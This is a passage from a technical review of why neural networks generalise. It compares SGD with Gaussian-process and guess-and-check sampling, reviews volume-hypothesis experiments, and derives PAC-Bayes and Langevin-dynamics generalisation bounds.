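Mingard and colleagues drew a million samples from the Gaussian process and found 913 functions that SGD training also produced. These functions made up 97.70% of the training runs and 99.96% of the Gaussian process samples. For most of them, the probabilities under SGD and under the Gaussian process agreed to within a factor of ten, although the average probability of a labelling of 100 images is only about 10⁻³⁰. The same few tens of functions accounted for 90% of each sample. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the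 Gaussian process.

This is weaker evidence than 913 separate agreements would be. Mingard and colleagues found that, in both samples, mistakes on different test images were nearly independent. If 30% of networks misread one image and 20% misread another, about 6% misread both. So if both methods have similar error rates on the same few difficult images, they will give similar probabilities to hundreds of functions. The comparison also covers only functions with few errors, because the others are too rare to appear in a million runs.

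In one simple case, gradient descent samples from the posterior exactly. Take the linear model f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ with initial weights drawn from a Gaussian prior and one training example, x = (1, 0) and y = 1. The gradient has no component along w₂, so training moves w₁ to 1 and leaves w₂ at its random initial value. Conditioning the prior on a perfect fit also sets w₁ to 1 and leaves w₂ with its prior distribution. Very wide networks trained with tiny steps behave roughly like linear models, which is one reason to expect some agreement between trained networks and randomly sampled ones.

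But this linear approximation does not fully describe SGD. When Mingard and colleagues sampled from it, the functions had an average error of 1.69%, close to that of SGD, but accounted for only 65.8% of the SGD runs. Two methods can therefore have similar test errors and still tend to produce different functions.

### Where the match weakens

Mingard and colleagues found similar agreement for images of clothing, film reviews and radar measurements, and for several variants of SGD. The agreement became closer as the number of MNIST training images rose from 1,000 to 20,000.

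Training settings still affected test error. With the Adam optimiser and cross-entropy, raising the batch size from 32 to 512 increased the average test error on MNIST from 1.13% to 2.67%. Quadrupling the learning rate then lowered it to 2.14%. The posterior does not depend on the batch size or the learning rate, so these changes come from the optimiser. Mingard and colleagues call them second-order effects. They are small compared with the 50% error of a random labelling, but a practitioner would care about an error rate that more than doubles.

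The trained networks matched the Gaussian process much less closely when Mingard and colleagues randomised 20% of the training labels. The Gaussian process then had a test error of 5.80%, compared with 13.4% for the trained networks. Functions found by both methods made up 99.3% of the Gaussian process samples but only 24.3% of the training runs. They attribute the weaker match to a weaker bias in the posterior. When the probabilities of functions differ by fewer orders of magnitude, other influences on training can more easily outweigh those differences.

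The method has several other limits:

- *Width.* The Gaussian process is exact only for infinitely wide networks.
- *Small tasks.* There are only two classes and at most 100 test inputs. Doubling the number of test inputs roughly squares the number of training runs needed.
- *The condition on the data.* With squared error, the Gaussian process conditions on outputs close to 1 or −1, which is stricter than requiring the right labels. For cross-entropy, Mingard and colleagues approximated the posterior that requires only the right labels, and the match was strong but less exact.
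- *Early stopping.* Most runs ended at the first perfect fit, so they show which function training reaches first, not where it would eventually settle.

Mingard and colleagues suggest that a search tends to find functions with large volumes first, long before it could reach a stationary distribution. This may help to explain why the function probabilities for trained and randomly sampled networks agree. Mingard and colleagues also ran one optimiser, Adagrad, for 64 more passes after it had fitted the training data, and the probabilities still agreed closely.

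### Cold posteriors

As Mingard and colleagues mention, Wenzel and colleagues (2020) found larger differences between SGD and Bayesian inference when they sampled finite-width networks with Monte Carlo methods. Their Bayesian networks predicted worse than networks trained with SGD, but improved when the researchers raised the inverse temperature b above the Bayesian value n. They called the resulting distribution a cold posterior. The improvement was puzzling because Bayes' rule should need no such correction if the model and prior are right.

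Later researchers traced much of the effect to the way the data were prepared. Aitchison (2020) pointed out that the makers of collections such as CIFAR-10 select images with clear labels. Suppose they keep an image only if three annotators independently choose the same label. If the network gives that label probability p, the probability that all three choose it is p³, so the log-likelihood of each image is three times as large and the Bayesian value of b is 3n. Izmailov and colleagues (2021) sampled far more thoroughly and found little sign of the effect unless they added randomly altered copies of the training images. These copies are not independent, so n is no longer the right count. Neither explanation implies that Bayes' rule fails for neural networks.

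### Guess and check and the volume hypothesis

Guess and check is the extreme case of a cold posterior, because it conditions the prior on a perfect fit. With few examples, a Gibbs measure whose loss counts mistakes is close to guess and check even at a moderate temperature. Suppose there are 16 examples with two classes, all labellings are equally likely under the prior, and each mistake multiplies the probability by e^(−5). Weights that make no mistakes then have (1 + e^(−5))^(−16), or about 90%, of the probability.

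Guess and check takes 1/P(fit) guesses on average, where P(fit) is the prior probability that a network fits all the training examples. If all labellings were equally likely, this would be about 4.3 billion guesses for 32 examples with two classes and 10³⁰ for 30 examples with ten classes. Networks produce some labellings more often than others, but the number of guesses still rises so quickly that researchers can use the method only on very small training sets.

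In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, Chiang and colleagues (2022) used guess and check to argue for the volume hypothesis, the claim that most of the volume of weights that fit the training data belongs to networks that generalise well. If that is true, guess and check should generalise well too, and the architecture would explain more of the success of neural networks than SGD does. Most tests judge how well guess and check generalises by comparing its accuracy with that of networks trained by gradient descent.

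### Tests with up to 32 examples

Chiang and colleagues compared guess and check with SGD at similar values of a normalised training loss, and found similar test accuracy. The normalisation is necessary because scaling up the weights of a ReLU network that classifies every example correctly lowers its cross-entropy without changing any predicted label.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, trace this agreement to the initial weights. Chiang and colleagues drew each weight uniformly between −1 and 1, a large range for a network of this kind, and large weights produce large outputs. If the correct output exceeds the other by m, the gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to m has size 1/(1 + e^m), which is 0.5 at m = 0 and 0.000045 at m = 10. SGD therefore almost stops changing the weights soon after it has fitted the examples, while the boundary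 between the classes is still close to some of those examples.

To test this, Peleg and Hein collected 2,000 networks that fit the training set using SGD and 2,000 using guess and check, for several initial distributions. The networks were versions of LeNet, a small convolutional network, and the training set was 16 MNIST images of the digits 0 and 7. With initial weights between −1 and 1, the average test accuracy was 83.6% for SGD and 82.8% for guess and check. With a standard initialisation that scales the weights to the size of each layer, SGD reached 96.3%. Guess and check did not improve, because rescaling a layer doesn't change the labels the network predicts.

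Peleg and Hein conclude that networks as good as those found by SGD occupy only a small part of the volume of weights that fit the training data. In their experiments, the architecture also has a large effect on accuracy. A random network would classify about half of new images correctly, but one that fits 16 images classifies about 83% correctly. Gradient training adds another 13.5 percentage points.

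Peleg and Hein also criticise the normalised loss that Chiang and colleagues use to compare networks of different widths. This loss divides a network's output by the product of its layers' Frobenius norms (the square root of the sum of a layer's squared weights). The Frobenius norm can greatly overstate how much a layer stretches its inputs. For example, the 64 × 64 identity matrix has Frobenius norm 8 but leaves the length of every input unchanged. Peleg and Hein therefore base their main conclusions on test accuracy, which rose with width for SGD but hardly changed for guess and check, and fell with depth for both.

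### Evidence from density estimates

Other researchers estimate the volume of weights at each level of training loss and test accuracy, which avoids drawing random weights until some happen to fit the training data. Ge Zhang (2022), in *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, did this with the Wang–Landau algorithm, which Mele and colleagues also used. His networks had three or four hidden layers of six or eight ReLU units. They learned to tell which arm of a two-armed spiral a point belongs to, using 40 training points, 20 on each arm.

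Sampled networks had higher test accuracy than trained ones in all eight of Zhang's comparisons, by 9 to 12 percentage points at equal training loss. For example, networks with four layers of eight units reached 78% after 5,000 passes with Adam, while networks sampled at the same loss averaged 87%.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues extended this approach to more realistic tasks in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability* (2025). They used molecular dynamics, a simulation technique from physics that uses the gradient to move through weight space. "Entropy" means the logarithm of volume. In many of their classification and regression models, the test performance that occupied the most volume at low training loss was similar to or better than that of carefully tuned SGD. The 2026 journal version adds that the advantage is greater in narrower networks. According to Pakman and colleagues,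 the advantage disappears in one of the examples when the network is wide enough.

*The Grokked Illusion* (2026) reports that sampled high-entropy networks also had an advantage in robustness. Networks first learned modular arithmetic, where the answer is the remainder after division, and then had to memorise noisy data as well. The sampled networks kept about 95% test accuracy on the original task, compared with about 75% for networks trained with AdamW, a variant of Adam.

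The conflict with Peleg and Hein may come partly from the different conditions placed on the networks. Ge Zhang samples networks at a given cross-entropy and keeps each weight between −2/√W and 2/√W, where W is the number of units per layer. With these bounds, a network can reach a very low loss only by separating the classes clearly. Guess and check accepts any network that gives the right labels, even if it barely separates the classes. Ordinary training can also lower the loss by making the weights larger.

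### Does the amount of data explain the conflict?

Pakman and colleagues propose a different explanation, based on sample size. Peleg and Hein used at most 32 training examples, while Pakman and colleagues regard the samples used by Yang and colleagues as large. Pakman and colleagues therefore measured the fitting volume at 30, 300 and 600 examples, divided equally among ten classes.

Their networks have binary weights, each −1 or 1, so volume is a count of weight settings. They estimate g(A, Q), the number of settings that classify A training images and Q test images correctly. This extends the density of states to include test performance. The Wang–Landau algorithm therefore has to visit all combinations of the two scores about equally often, not just all levels of training error.

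To make this feasible, they considered only the six highest training scores and a ten-percentage-point range of test accuracies. They divided this range among four or six overlapping searches that sometimes exchanged weight settings. The slowest calculation took 645 hours.

Among weight settings with a perfect training score, the density has a sharp peak at one test accuracy, so nearly all of these settings have a test accuracy close to it. Pakman and colleagues use this peak accuracy as the result for random sampling. They also trained the same networks by gradient descent on the full training set and by SGD, using a method designed for binary weights together with Adam. The base network has one convolutional layer and 75,958 weights. The deeper one has a second convolutional layer, and the wider one has twice as many units in its hidden layer. Each cell gives the test accuracy in percent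 for random sampling, gradient descent and SGD, in that order.

| Data and network | 30 examples | 300 examples | 600 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 28.5 / 58.7 / 55.9 | 66.6 / 83.2 / 78.3 | 75.0 / 88.5 / 81.7 |
| MNIST, deeper | 29.5 / 55.2 / 46.2 | 70.5 / 78.8 / 77.0 | 72.9 / 85.5 / 80.0 |
| MNIST, wider | 30.9 / 59.5 / 58.0 | 68.7 / 84.1 / 83.6 | 77.1 / 89.0 / 87.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 31.7 / 58.8 / 56.3 | 62.1 / 76.5 / 69.4 | 67.3 / 76.4 / 75.7 |
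| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 32.4 / 53.6 / 49.9 | 61.5 / 72.8 / 67.6 | 65.6 / 71.0 / 72.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 33.4 / 61.2 / 59.0 | 62.0 / 77.5 / 76.9 | 68.1 / 79.6 / 79.8 |

For the base network on MNIST, the advantage of gradient descent over random sampling falls from 30.2 points with 30 examples to 13.5 points with 600. All twelve gaps in the table (two training methods for each of six rows) narrow between 30 and 300 examples, but four widen between 300 and 600. The gap for gradient descent with the deeper network on MNIST widens most, from 8.3 to 12.6 points. The other three widen by about one point or less, well within the reported spread of the SGD results.

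Random sampling is less accurate than gradient training by at least 5.4 points throughout the table. In every row, random sampling with 600 examples is also less accurate than either training method with 300, so here switching to gradient training raises accuracy more than doubling the data does.

On MNIST, gradient descent's advantage over random sampling shrinks in percentage points as the number of examples grows, but the ratio of their errors rises. With 30 examples, the base network's error under random sampling is 1.7 times its error under gradient descent, and with 600 it is 2.2 times. The ratio also rises for the other two MNIST networks, but it falls for all three on Fashion-MNIST. Part of the narrowing in percentage points on MNIST therefore comes from both methods making fewer errors.

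Sample size alone does not explain the earlier conflict either. Ge Zhang found an advantage for random sampling with only 40 examples. The difficulty of the task probably matters too, since 40 points may be a lot for a spiral in a plane but very few for images. Mingard and colleagues found near-equality with 10,000 images, which fits the trend, but their networks were very wide and had continuous weights.

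Pakman and colleagues say they aim to isolate geometric effects, not to model modern large-scale training. They regard the volume hypothesis as a consequence of simplicity bias rather than a separate explanation, because whether a network generalises well depends on the target and the new data as well as the training set.

### What width and depth do in a solvable case

Experiments disagree about how the size of a network affects random sampling. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) prove results about matrix factorisation, a simpler problem in which the learner reconstructs an unknown matrix from a few measurements, each a weighted sum of its entries. The learner represents the matrix as a product W_d ⋯ W₂W₁, like a network with d layers, possibly with an activation function between layers. Random weights have zero probability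 of fitting real-valued measurements exactly, so guess and check accepts any weights whose training loss is below a fixed threshold.

For example, suppose a 2 × 2 matrix has the rows (1, 2) and (2, ?). The known entries are the training data, and the missing one tests generalisation. If the matrix has rank one, meaning its rows are multiples of each other, the missing entry must be 4, but without that assumption it could be any number.

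Their first theorem states that guess and check gets worse as the middle layers become wider, until it predicts no better than weights drawn without looking at the training data. This again follows from the central limit theorem, because each entry of W₂W₁ is a sum over the units of the middle layer. For very wide layers the entries become independent Gaussians, so knowing three of them reveals nothing about the fourth. For Gaussian weights, the training data changes the chance of generalising well by at most order 1/√k, where k is the width.

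The theorem assumes an antisymmetric activation function, such as tanh or the identity, so it does not cover ReLU. The weights must be drawn independently from a symmetric distribution that meets mild conditions, scaled to the layer width. The acceptance threshold must also stay fixed as the width grows, and the theorem does not settle whether a stricter threshold at each width would help.

An earlier theorem by Soltanolkotabi and colleagues shows that gradient descent generalises in a case that the width theorem also covers. Their theorem applies to two-layer networks with no activation function, very small initial weights and measurements that approximately preserve the size of every low-rank matrix. Together, the two theorems show that gradient descent can generalise where guess and check fails.

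These results do not show that random sampling fails for every very wide network. In matrix factorisation, each column of the matrix is the network's output for a different unit vector, and these vectors do not overlap. Images of the same digit, however, overlap, so their outputs stay correlated even at infinite width. Mingard and colleagues' infinitely wide networks used such correlations to reach a test error of 1.61%.

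Alexander and colleagues' second theorem shows that the probability that guess and check fits the data but generalises badly falls at least as fast as a constant divided by the depth. Depth helps because a product of many random square matrices is usually close to rank one. Small differences in how much the matrices stretch different directions multiply, so if each layer stretched one direction 1.5 times as much as another, 20 layers would stretch it more than 3,000 times as much. Random deep products therefore resemble a rank-one target even before any data are used.

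This proof requires stricter conditions. The network must have no activation function, the target must have rank one and norm one, the weights must be Gaussian, and the prior must rescale their product to norm one. The measurements must also approximately preserve the size of low-rank matrices, as before. The prior helps because it favours the same kind of matrix as the target.

In experiments on 5 × 5 matrices with 15 measurements, guess and check behaved as the theorems predict, even with an activation function similar to ReLU. Gradient descent generalised well at all widths and depths, though less well with that activation function. The next table compares the effects of width and depth on random sampling.

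| Work | Task | Wider | Deeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ge Zhang | spiral, 40 points | worse | better |
| Peleg and Hein | two-class images | little change | worse |
| Pakman and colleagues | ten-class images, binary weights | usually better | mixed |
| Alexander and colleagues | matrix factorisation | worse | better |

According to the theorems, changing a network's width or depth changes the prior over functions, which can improve or worsen predictions depending on the target. The direction of the effect can therefore differ between tasks.

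### How more data change the volumes

Suppose one network is trained on 60 MNIST images and another on all 60,000. Both fit the 60 images, but the second classifies new images much more accurately. Why does training on the 60 images never produce the second network?

Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, compared the volumes of the low-loss regions around networks trained on a small dataset and networks trained on more data. They moved the weights in 500 random directions and recorded how far they could go before the loss on the small training set exceeded 0.1. The regions around the networks trained on more data were much smaller. Solutions that generalise well therefore exist even when data are scarce, but they are sharp, and the flatter solutions found by training on the small set generalise worse.

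Adding data shrinks nearly all the regions, and those around networks that have not learned from the new examples shrink fastest. Many of these disappear because the networks' loss rises above the limit. On image tasks, when the regions were measured with a given amount of data, the network trained on that amount had the largest one. The greatest distance the weights could move fell as a power of the number of examples. The exponent was about −0.18 for a standard network on MNIST, so ten times as much data reduced the distance by about a third. If this held in every direction for a network with 100,000 weights, the volume would fall by a factor of about 10^18,000.

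Wrongly labelled data have an even stronger effect. Networks that also had to fit a few false labels had much smaller regions than networks trained only on correct labels. Most sharp solutions are therefore probably bad, so looking for sharpness would not help find the good ones.

Fan and colleagues say these results support the volume hypothesis, but they test whether gradient descent finds large regions of low training loss. Pakman and colleagues test a different version, that most weights that fit the training data generalise well, which depends on the total volume of all such regions. Fan and colleagues' random sample of directions can also miss a few long ones that contain most of a region's volume, a weakness that Scherlis and Belrose tried to correct. Fan and colleagues think the differences on image tasks are too large for such errors to matter.

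The pattern did not always hold for a spiral-shaped data set or for arithmetic modulo 97, where the trained network sometimes had a smaller region than networks trained on more data. These differences were about as large as those between random seeds. Fan and colleagues suggest that many small regions could together have more volume than a few large ones.

The arithmetic task also shows grokking, in which a network fits its training data early and learns to generalise much later. Between 500 and 5,000 passes through the data, the training loss hardly changed, while test accuracy rose sharply and the volume of the region around the weights steadily fell. Networks that have learned the arithmetic rule might still occupy more volume in total, because there could be many more of these smaller regions.

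## What can be proved about the test error of a Gibbs sample

Guess and check is too slow to run on more than a few dozen examples, but we can still prove how well its results would generalise with larger training sets. Here, "test error" means the chance of a mistake on a new example from the same source as the training data.

### Guess and check

Suppose random weights compute the target function, which produced the labels, with probability p. A draw that computes the target always fits the training data, so guess and check stops after at most 1/p draws on average.

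This list of networks could be drawn before seeing any data. A network with test error ε fits n independent examples with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−εn). The chance that at least one of the 1/p networks has test error above ε and still fits every example is at most about e^(−εn)/p, which becomes small once ε exceeds ln(1/p)/n. If p = e^(−100) and n = 10,000, the bound on the test error is about 1%, although finding the network would take up to 3 × 10⁴³ draws.

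Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, make this argument exact. For p below 1/2 and δ below 1/5, they prove that guess and check returns a network with test error below ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, whenever

n > (ln(1/p) + 3 ln(2/δ))/ε

The second term is needed because the number of draws is random and depends on the training set. In the example, with δ = 0.01, this term raises the bound from 1% to 1.16%.

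The theorem implies that the volume hypothesis holds whenever n is large enough compared with ln(1/p). For example, with p = e^(−100) and n = 10,000, it is almost certain that less than one part in eight million of the volume of fitting weights has a test error of 2% or more. The theorem is weak for very small training sets. With 16 examples, as in Peleg and Hein's main experiment, it guarantees a better-than-chance test error only if about a third of random networks compute the target.

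#### A smaller teacher network

To bound p, Buzaglo and colleagues assume that a narrow "teacher" network produced the labels. The wider "student" has the same depth, and each weight in both networks takes one of Q values, including zero. The prior makes all these values equally likely, and the activation function must map 0 to 0.

Consider a student with d₀ inputs, d₁ hidden units, one output and no biases. It computes the same function as a teacher with d₁* hidden units if d₁* of its units copy the teacher's weights and the outgoing weights of the others are zero. The incoming weights of the spare units are free. This fixes d₀d₁* + d₁ weights, so

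ln(1/p) ≤ (d₀d₁* + d₁) ln Q

With 784 inputs, 10 teacher units, 1,000 student units and Q = 4, the right-hand side is about 12,300, so about 123,000 examples guarantee a test error below 10%. If one had to fix every weight of the student, the same argument would require about 10.9 million examples.

The student's width matters more in deeper networks, because each copied unit must be unaffected by all the spare units in the layer below. Giving every hidden unit an adjustable scaling factor reduces the effect of width, since setting one factor to zero switches off a whole unit.

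Nobody knows how small a teacher for real images could be, so Buzaglo and colleagues use the size of ImageNet to calculate how small it would have to be for their bound to match the test errors of standard networks. For ResNet50, with a test error of 25%, the teacher would need 5% of the student's channels per layer and about 159,000 weights. They cannot check whether such a teacher exists, and their theorem is for two classes while ImageNet has 1,000, so the calculation does not certify any network's error. The theorem also covers only guess and check, not SGD.

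### PAC-Bayes bounds

PAC-Bayes bounds apply to any distribution q over weights, including one that depends on the training data. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".) A common version for errors between 0 and 1 holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the training set:

κ(training error, test error) ≤ [KL(q ‖ prior) + ln(2√n/δ)]/n

Both errors are averages over weights drawn from q. The function κ measures the gap between them:

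κ(s, t) = s ln(s/t) + (1 − s) ln((1 − s)/(1 − t))

If the training error s is zero, κ is −ln(1 − t), which is nearly t when t is small. The right-hand side is then almost exactly the bound on the test error. Its parts have the following roles:

- *KL(q ‖ prior)* is the price of adapting the weights to the data. It is zero only if q is the prior itself.
- *ln(2√n/δ)* is the price of confidence. For n = 10,000 and δ = 0.01 it is 9.9, which adds only 0.1 percentage points.
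- *n* divides both prices, so the same move away from the prior costs less with more data.

One must choose the prior before seeing the data, but it need not express anyone's beliefs.

Maurer, Mirzaei and Pontil (2026), in *Generalization of Gibbs and Langevin Monte Carlo Algorithms in the Interpolation Regime*, give a short proof. Weights drawn from the prior do not depend on the training set, so their training error is usually close to their test error. More precisely, the average of exp(nκ) over such weights and over training sets is at most 2√n, for n of at least 8. Drawing from q instead multiplies the probability of each setting by q(w)/prior(w). Dividing exp(nκ) by this ratio cancels the change, so the average is still at most 2√n. Markov's inequality states that a positive quantity exceeds 1/δ times its average with probability at most δ. Taking logarithms gives, for a single draw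 w,

nκ ≤ ln(q(w)/prior(w)) + ln(2√n/δ)

A similar argument bounds the average test error over draws, with the log-ratio replaced by its mean, the KL divergence. For guess and check, the log-ratio is ln(1/P(fit)) for every weight setting that fits all the training examples, where P(fit) is the prior probability of drawing such a setting. The bound is then about ln(1/P(fit))/n, without any assumption about a teacher.

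#### Why the Gibbs measure minimises a bound of this kind

Another version of the bound fixes b in advance and avoids κ:

average test error ≤ E_q[L] + (1/b) KL(q ‖ prior) + ln(1/δ)/b + b/(8n)

Here L is the training error itself. The Gibbs measure minimises the sum of the first two terms, and the other terms do not depend on q, so it gives the smallest bound of any distribution at that b. The last term is 12.5 percentage points at b = n, so this version is of little use at low temperatures.

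The bound with κ works at any temperature if we can find the KL divergence. When L lies between 0 and 1, the log-ratio for a Gibbs measure is −bL(w) − ln Z, which is at most b. This gives a bound of about b/n. With n = 10,000 examples, a 1% guarantee would require b to be about 100, and at that value the weights may hardly fit the data. The same bound holds when the labels are random, so it cannot be informative at temperatures low enough for the network to fit such labels, and a better bound has to depend on the data.

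PAC-Bayes bounds cover SGD in principle, because q can be the distribution of its final weights, but nobody can compute the KL divergence of that distribution from the prior. The divergence is infinite if SGD ends in a set of weight vectors that has zero prior probability, such as a surface in weight space.

### The volume of weights that fit about as well

A bound by Maurer (2025), in *Generalization of the Gibbs algorithm with high probability at low temperatures*, depends on the data through the volume of good fits. Let V(t) be the prior probability of weights with training error at most t. For a drawn setting w and any r, keeping only the weights with training error up to L(w) + r in the integral for Z gives

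Z ≥ exp(−b(L(w) + r)) V(L(w) + r)

The log-ratio for w is therefore at most

br + ln(1/V(L(w) + r))

and one can choose the r that makes this smallest. Suppose that w fits 10,000 examples perfectly, b is 100,000, and random weights have a training error of at most 0.001 with probability e^(−100). Taking r = 0.001 gives 100 + 100 = 200, and the test error is at most about 2%. Maurer uses figures of this order for MNIST and considers them realistic.

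The volume V includes weights far from w, so the bound for one network improves if there are many other good fits anywhere in weight space. This supports the idea that large volumes of low-loss weights help generalisation, but it does not show that one flat minimum generalises better than one sharp minimum.

If the prior gives perfect fits a positive probability P(fit), the bound approaches ln(1/P(fit))/n as b grows. This limit separates true labels from random ones. Each network produces only one labelling of the n inputs, so with two classes and random labels, P(fit) is 2⁻ⁿ on average. For 10,000 examples, ln(1/P(fit)) is then about 6,900 or more, and the bound is at least about 50%, which is the true error.

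Maurer's bound gives no usable value for real networks, because estimating a probability as small as e^(−100) would take impractically many random draws. He describes the bound as apparently incomputable. The Wang–Landau algorithm can estimate probabilities this small, but it took weeks for the networks of Pakman and colleagues. The bound also assumes that the weights are drawn from the Gibbs measure or certain similar distributions, so it does not cover ordinary SGD.

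### Using errors at higher temperatures

Maurer, Mirzaei and Pontil replace this volume with a quantity that sampling can estimate. Let M(b) be the average training loss of weights drawn from the Gibbs measure at inverse temperature b. Differentiating −ln Z(b) gives M(b), and Z(0) = 1, so

−ln Z(b) = ∫₀ᵇ M(γ) dγ

Physicists use this identity to compute free energies and call the method thermodynamic integration. If a drawn network has zero training loss, its log-ratio is exactly the area under the curve of M from 0 to b. The average log-ratio over draws is the KL divergence, which equals this area minus bM(b). The curve never rises, because its slope is minus the variance of the loss.

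The area can differ greatly between two tasks even if the training error ends near zero in both. Take two classes and 10,000 examples:

- *A learnable task.* Random weights compute the target with probability e^(−100), and all other weights have a training error of 1/2. The mean error stays near 1/2 until b is about 200, then drops to almost zero. The area is 100, which gives a bound of about 1%.
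- *Random labels.* All labellings are equally likely under the prior. The mean error is 1/(1 + e^(b/n)), which is still 47.5% at b = 1,000 but only 0.005% at b = 100,000. The area is about 6,930, which gives a bound of about 50%.

Small training errors at high temperature therefore guarantee small test errors at low temperature.

#### Experiments with true and random labels

Maurer and colleagues tested this on two-class versions of MNIST (digits 0–4 against 5–9) and CIFAR-10 (animals against vehicles), with 8,000 training examples. They sampled weights at values of b from 0 to 64,000 using stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which is Langevin dynamics with gradients from random batches.

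With true MNIST labels and two hidden layers, the training error fell from 50% at b = 0 to 17% at b = 500 and 10% at b = 1,000. With random labels, the same type of network reached a training error of about 10% or less only at b = 64,000.

The measured area is not a rigorous bound, because SGLD only approximates the Gibbs measure. Maurer and colleagues estimate that existing convergence theorems would require step sizes of about 10⁻⁷, even under favourable assumptions, but they used 0.01 and 0.005. They therefore multiply the area by the smallest calibration factor that makes the bound for random labels at least 50% at every temperature, and use the same factor for the true labels.

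The table gives their results for true labels, with the bound and the SGLD error at b = 64,000.

| Data and network | Calibration factor | SGLD test error | Calibrated bound | SGD test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, two hidden layers | 0.77 | 4.98% | 8.60% | 3.64% |
| MNIST, three hidden layers | 0.26 | 5.49% | 13.14% | 3.63% |
| MNIST, LeNet-5 | 0.08 | 3.17% | 3.75% | 3.08% |
| CIFAR-10, two hidden layers | 0.89 | 17.19% | 22.66% | 14.23% |
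| CIFAR-10, three hidden layers | 0.24 | 17.82% | 28.07% | 14.15% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 0.18 | 9.03% | 20.30% | 9.33% |

All six calibrated bounds are numerically informative and exceed the measured test errors. On each task, the bounds at b = 1,000 rank the three networks in the same order as their SGLD test errors at b = 64,000. The bounds are much looser for classification across all ten MNIST classes, where one fully connected network has a test error of 3.4% and a bound of 24.7%.

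The calibration forces the bounds for random labels up to 50%, so their success is not independent evidence. The results for true labels are a real test, but they assume that the measured area is wrong by the same factor for both kinds of labels. Maurer and colleagues justify this assumption only for simplified models such as linear regression. For LeNet-5 the correction divides the area by about 12, so the tightest bound in the table relies heavily on the correction.

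The SGD errors are also below the bounds, but no theorem guarantees this. Maurer and colleagues suggest the bounds may transfer to SGD because it is the zero-temperature limit of SGLD, and they call their evidence preliminary.

### Langevin training before equilibrium

Langevin dynamics may take far too long to reach the Gibbs measure, but one can bound its test error at any time during training. Harel, Wolanowsky and colleagues (2025) do this in *Temperature is All You Need for Generalization in Langevin Dynamics*, using the fact that the KL divergence between the distribution of the weights and the Gibbs measure never increases. Tsipory and colleagues later used the same inequality to bound the training loss.

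Let q_t be the distribution at time t, and let training start from the prior. The definition of the Gibbs measure gives

KL(q_t ‖ prior) = KL(q_t ‖ Gibbs) − b E_t[L] − ln Z

where E_t[L] is the average training loss at time t. The first term on the right is at most its initial value, which is b E₀[L] + ln Z. Substituting this cancels ln Z:

KL(q_t ‖ prior) ≤ b (E₀[L] − E_t[L])

The weights can therefore move away from the prior only as far as the fall in the loss allows. Dropping the last term and using a PAC-Bayes bound, Harel and colleagues obtain

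average test error − average training error ≤ √[(b E₀[L] + ln(1/δ))/(2n)]

The abstract gives a weaker version with n in place of 2n. Training can use cross-entropy loss even though the errors are measured by counting mistakes. The bound does not depend on the training time, the number of weights or the size of the gradients. Some earlier bounds that also held at all training times grew exponentially with b.

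For two classes, the initial cross-entropy is typically around 0.7. With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.01, the bound on the gap between training and test error is 19 percentage points at b = 1,000 and a useless 59 at b = 10,000. The bound also holds for random labels, whose test error is 50%, so at b = 1,000 the average training error on them must stay above 31%, which means the noise prevents the network from memorising them. Harel and colleagues stress that more noise reduces the gap but does not necessarily reduce the test error, because it can also raise the training error.

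The bounds were informative but not tight on a few small two-class tasks, including versions of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. The training error plus the bound on the gap between training and test error was below 50%, the error rate of random guessing.

Maurer and colleagues improve the result for processes that have moved closer to the Gibbs measure. Let λ be the fraction of the initial KL divergence from the Gibbs measure that remains. They prove that

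KL(q_t ‖ prior) ≤ λ b E₀[L] + (1 − λ) ∫₀ᵇ M(γ) dγ

At the start of training, λ is 1 and the right-hand side is b E₀[L]. If training converges to the Gibbs measure, λ falls to zero and the right-hand side becomes the area. In the learnable example at b = 100,000, b E₀[L] is 50,000 and the area is 100. If λ is 0.01 and the training error is close to zero, the bound on the test error is about 6%. But nobody can measure λ in a large network, and barriers in the loss can make λ fall extremely slowly.

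Ordinary SGD does not meet the conditions of these theorems. Harel and colleagues derive their formula for continuous-time Langevin dynamics with equal noise in all directions and either a pull towards zero that matches the initial distribution or a bounded weight space. Their general theorem allows other kinds of noise and discrete steps, but it requires knowing a stationary distribution and how it compares with the prior, and for SGD this distribution is usually unknown. If SGD's noise acts in only a few directions, the weights may also concentrate on a surface, which can make the KL divergence infinite.

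### One draw or an average over draws

A bound on the average test error of Gibbs samples still allows some samples to have much higher error. If the average is 1%, Markov's inequality implies only that at most a tenth of the samples have errors of 10% or more. Training usually produces one network, so the theorems for single samples by Buzaglo and colleagues and by Maurer are more relevant to practice. For Langevin training, the single-sample bound is weaker because Harel and colleagues have to replace the average initial loss with the largest possible initial loss, which can be infinite with cross-entropy and Gaussian weights.

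One can also average the predictions of many draws instead of using one network. By Jensen's inequality, the cross-entropy of the averaged probabilities is at most the average cross-entropy of the individual draws. A majority vote between two classes has a weaker guarantee. Whenever the vote is wrong, at least half of the draws are wrong, so its error rate is at most twice their average error rate.

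Watanabe calculated the difference for negative log-likelihood when n is large. For regular models, the formulas in *Equations of States in Statistical Learning for a Nonparametrizable and Regular Case* (2009) give

average test loss of single draws − test loss of averaged predictions ≈ ν/b

The constant ν measures how much the log-probabilities of examples vary between draws. If the model has d weights and can represent the data source exactly, ν is d/2. In that case, at the Bayesian temperature (b = n), averaged predictions have an excess loss of d/(2n), while a single draw has d/n. The difference shrinks at lower temperatures because the draws become more alike.

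In *Equations of States in Singular Statistical Estimation* (2007), Watanabe extends the theory to degenerate models, for which the excess loss of averaged predictions at b = n is about the learning coefficient divided by n. He also shows how to estimate the rise from training loss to test loss using only the training data. At b = n, the rise is about twice the difference between the average training loss of single draws and the training loss of averaged predictions. If these training losses are 0.30 and 0.27, the expected rise is 0.06 for both, which gives test losses of 0.36 and 0.33. These are large-sample estimates, averaged over possible training sets, so they can be numerically useful but do not guarantee anything about one training set. They also require samples from the Gibbs measure, which ordinary SGD does not provide.
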